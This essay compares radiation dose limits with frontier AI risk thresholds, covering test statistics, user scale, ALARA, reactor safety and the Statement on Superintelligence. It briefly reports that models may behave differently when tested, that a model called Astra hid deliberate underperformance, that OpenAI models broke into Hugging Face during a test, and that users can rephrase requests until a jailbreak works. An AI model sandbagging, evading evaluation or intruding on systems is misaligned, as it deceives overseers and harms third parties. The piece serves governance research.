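Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but they usually focus on weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the race to build the atomic bomb, deterrence, international inspection and, more recently, the regulation of nuclear power plants. The review does not discuss radiation dose limits, and a search for papers comparing those limits with AI thresholds found none. The closest match was a newsletter essay about harms rather than thresholds, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* It suggests that some harm from AI may build up slowly, as with toxic chemicals and radiation, and that nobody will be able to identify the individual victims.

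Other researchers have compared AI thresholds with the safety targets for reactors and aircraft. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which are defined by how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might be a limit, in percentage points, on how much AI may raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size.

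A dose limit has some features of both. It applies to a quantity that an employer can measure, and anyone can multiply the dose by the estimated risk per sievert to get a chance of death. Nobody has a similar conversion factor for a score on a hacking test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses one developer's rules, recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in terms of likelihood and severity.

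The four lessons that follow are inferences from the radiation record, although published work on AI supports parts of them.

### A threshold covers the harm its authors had in mind

The 1934 X-ray limit was based on burns and changes in the blood. It prevented burns but allowed doses that, by modern estimates, carry a large risk of cancer. An AI company could likewise set a careful threshold for one danger and miss another.

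Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's framework included safeguards for models still in development, but they did not apply to these models because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

AI companies have not set thresholds for every danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies and found that Anthropic had none. Anthropic had put off defining one, then dropped the category in February 2026, although it continued to test for cyber capabilities.

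One objection to this lesson is that nobody can write a threshold for a harm they have not imagined. Another is that a limit can protect against harms its authors ignored. For example, cutting X-ray doses to prevent burns also prevented some cancers, because the same radiation causes both.

Compute thresholds have a similar advantage, since more computation tends to improve many of a model's abilities at once, including ones that no test covers. Protecting a model's weights from theft also helps prevent misuse, whatever the thief intended. Some broad measures are therefore worth keeping alongside the specific thresholds, even though a compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

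### What 300 clean test runs can show

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If the model has a chance *p* of failing on each request, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is

(1 − *p*)^300

This falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.00994, or just under 1 percent. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent under the conditions of the test. But much lower rates would still produce many failures in a million uses:

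| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 runs | Expected failures in a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 5 percent | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74 percent | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 percent | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7 percent | 10 |

The test is almost useless for telling the last two rows apart. The developer would need about 3 million runs without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one in a million. The last column counts only dangerous requests like those in the test, and a popular model would take much longer to receive a million of these than to have a million ordinary conversations.

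The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the developer repeated 30 requests ten times each, it has learned mainly about those 30. Users can also keep trying. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Anyone who gets one can then publish the wording that worked.

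Aviation has a much stricter target. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on a meeting of experts, cites the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Showing from flight hours alone that an aircraft meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts and the backups for each part.

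AI developers cannot yet do the same for a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concludes that scientists do not understand AI well enough to build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025.

AI developers have some advantages over the radiation committees, and these are the best objection to drawing too close a parallel. They can run a test a million times without waiting 25 years for a cancer to appear. They can also hire experts to attack the model, and 300 failed attacks by experts are better evidence than 300 refusals of ordinary requests.

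This helps most with failures that are visible at once, such as a forbidden answer, and less when the harm depends on what a person does with the answer months later. Anthropic tried to measure that kind of delayed harm in a trial of lab work, but the results were ambiguous.

A company also cannot assume that it would hear about the harm. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that people reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024. One estimate of the total worldwide damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the FBI receives reports mostly from Americans and the larger figure includes spending on cyber defense. But if most cybercrime goes unreported, a lack of reported attacks using a particular model is weak evidence that there were none.

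### More users, more possible attackers

Committees cut the limits for workers in 1948 and 1958 largely because more people were receiving radiation. *Beyond the Threshold*, a conference abstract on the history of radiation rules, argues that even the linear no-threshold model was partly an administrative response to changes in who was exposed and how exposure was monitored.

Each new user of an AI system adds to the risk to other people, because any user could be an attacker and most of the people harmed by misuse are not the users. A radiation worker's risk of cancer, by contrast, does not rise when his employer hires someone else.

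Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that each one succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. Suppose one user in a million attempts a serious attack each year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success does $1 billion of damage. With a million users, the expected harm is $10 million a year. With 100 million users, it is $1 billion a year, although the model is no more capable than before. A threshold that considers only the model's ability would treat the two cases alike.

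Anterola and colleagues also account for how a company releases a model. They multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. People who have the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The researchers' values for cyberattacks are illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set any number.

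A good practical objection to revising thresholds often is that a company can also raise them. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons, which probably raised it. The ICRP avoided changing its advice often because it thought this would cause confusion. A company could meet both concerns by naming in advance the events that will trigger a review, such as a tenfold increase in users.

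With AI thresholds, revision may also come too late. A lower dose limit protects everyone from the day it takes effect, but a company that tightens a threshold after publishing a model's weights cannot get the copies back.

### Safeguards below the threshold

Around 1960, the average American radiation worker received roughly 3 mSv a year, while the limit averaged 50. Over a 47-year career, that adds up to 141 mSv. At the ICRP's 1990 estimate of 4 percent per sievert, that dose carries about a 0.6 percent risk of fatal cancer, compared with 9.4 percent for someone who received 50 mSv every year. The experts of 1960 had badly underestimated the risk, but most workers were so far below the limit that the mistake did them little harm. ALARA does not fully explain these low doses, since the ICRP admitted that employers had seldom deliberately applied early versions of the principle.

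An AI company could do something similar by monitoring its models and screening requests before a model reaches a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes placing the threshold several levels before the point that must never be reached. If a model that can copy itself would be unacceptable, for example, the threshold should be well short of that ability. This works only if the margin is larger than the error in judging where the danger begins, whereas safeguards that apply to every model do not depend on that judgment.

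But applying ALARA requires some way to decide when to stop reducing doses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suggest spending up to $5,200 to avoid one person-rem because it has estimated the harm that a person-rem causes, whereas AI companies have no equivalent unit.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers the British version of the rule, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets a company stop when the cost of further protection would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the harm might count as infinite, and any reduction in that chance would then justify any cost. The paper suggests ALARP eases this problem, but this is unconvincing because ALARP also requires comparing costs with the size of the risk. The rule is more useful for limited harms such as fraud, and for safeguards so cheap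 that they are worth having on almost any estimate.

Partial protection may also reduce risk less with AI than it does with radiation. Under the linear model, halving the dose halves the risk. But if a company closes half the known ways around its screening software, attackers can still share the other half.

### Four differences

A sievert received in 1990 did about as much damage as one received in 1945, even though the ICRP's estimate of that damage changed about tenfold. Researchers could therefore keep learning from the atomic bomb survivors for decades and apply the results to current workers. AI companies replace their models every few months, and evidence about one model may not apply to the next. Experts at the meeting described by OECD named this as an obstacle to setting precise risk limits, along with the wide range of uses for each model. Others there replied that nuclear power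 had also been new when people began discussing its thresholds. That is a good argument for starting early, but the radiation that nuclear engineers dealt with did not change every few months.

Exceeding the two kinds of limit also has different consequences. An employer who lets a worker exceed the dose limit has normally broken the rules. A company whose model crosses a capability threshold usually has to add safeguards, and may then release it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts 16 developers that signed, and finds that the threshold definitions in use are still largely qualitative. Such a threshold does not imply that weaker models are safe, so finding a dangerous one would not contradict it. The difference from dose limits is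 smaller in practice, because a company may release a model below the threshold without the extra safeguards. The ICRP also denied that its limits separated safety from danger.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas radium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. If the model does, even 3 million clean runs would show only how it behaves when tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes a separate threshold for models that can deceive their evaluators. A company would have trouble enforcing it, since a model good enough at deception might hide that ability from them. Astra could already hide deliberate underperformance when testers told it to.

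The most important difference is how much harm a single failure can do. A radiation limit that was too high injured workers one at a time, and most of the committees' corrections came decades after the original mistake. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, warn that advanced AI could cause large, irreversible harm across national borders. A severe enough failure would leave no later committee to correct the limit.

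Reactor safety is a better model than dose limits for that kind of danger, because it deals with rare disasters rather than daily exposure. Behrens and Özcan report that American operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. With 100 reactors exactly at those limits, there would be a damaged core about once a century and a large release about once in 10,000 years, on average. France's limit for core damage is a tenth of the American one. Engineers can estimate these chances before an accident, but they understand pumps and valves far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

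### Should expert agreement be enough to lift a ban?

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text and defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want to ban its development until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former national security advisor Susan Rice and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. In 2026 the institute's website showed the number 134,015 beside the statement, apparently a count of signatures.

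Signatories describe their demand differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023.

The radiation record suggests that scientific consensus should not be enough to lift such a ban. Mutscheller, Sievert and Wintz arrived at similar limits in the 1920s and early 1930s, and committees on both sides of the Atlantic adopted figures close to theirs. By modern estimates, those limits allowed dangerous doses. In 1977 the ICRP thought it unlikely that anyone had missed a major hazard at the recommended levels, but by 1990 its estimate of the cancer risk had risen fourfold.

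The signatories also ask for public support, but that adds little evidence about safety, since parents in Los Angeles asked shoe shops for X-rays. Public support may also depend on scientific agreement, the other condition. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If scientists did agree, many of those people would presumably support developing it.

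Public support matters more for deciding how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public and its representatives. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with measuring the risk. Starr suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, the rate the ICRP later used as its benchmark for safe industries. Khlaaf and Myers West present nuclear safety as an example of democratic deliberation, but dose limits are a poor example, because a committee outside the government's control set the American limits until about 1960. Their criticism of the AI companies does not depend on the nuclear example.

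If expert agreement can never settle whether the evidence is good enough, the ban is permanent, because somebody has to make that judgment. The early radiation experts' agreement added little because they had used similar methods. Agreement would be worth more if it came from groups that used different methods and had no stake in the result. The radiation record therefore supports asking what a consensus is based on, which the statement does not specify.

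The other conclusion is that imperfect limits are much better than none. Workers who kept to the limits of the 1930s avoided the burns and amputations that early operators suffered. Among the women studied who started dial painting in the 1930s and 1940s, after most plants had banned lip-pointing, none developed either of the radium cancers. Later committees corrected many of the remaining mistakes. If committees had waited for the evidence available in 1990, hospitals would have spent almost 60 years with either no dose limit or no X-rays, and people would have died either way.

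On this view, AI companies and governments should set thresholds now and improve them as they learn. AI thresholds at least came before any catastrophe, whereas Behrens and Özcan point out that other industries often waited for a disaster before setting safety rules. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for its federal dams in 1978, after several had failed.

"Most injuries" is easier to defend for burns and radium poisoning than for cancer, since nobody knows how many X-ray workers died from doses within the old limits. The argument also depends on people surviving their mistakes and noticing them. That is a reasonable assumption for harms that occur as many small incidents, such as fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, but much less so for superintelligence if the signatories are right about the danger. A government could consistently accept both conclusions by using provisional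 thresholds for today's models while refusing to accept expert agreement alone as grounds for letting anyone build a superintelligent one.
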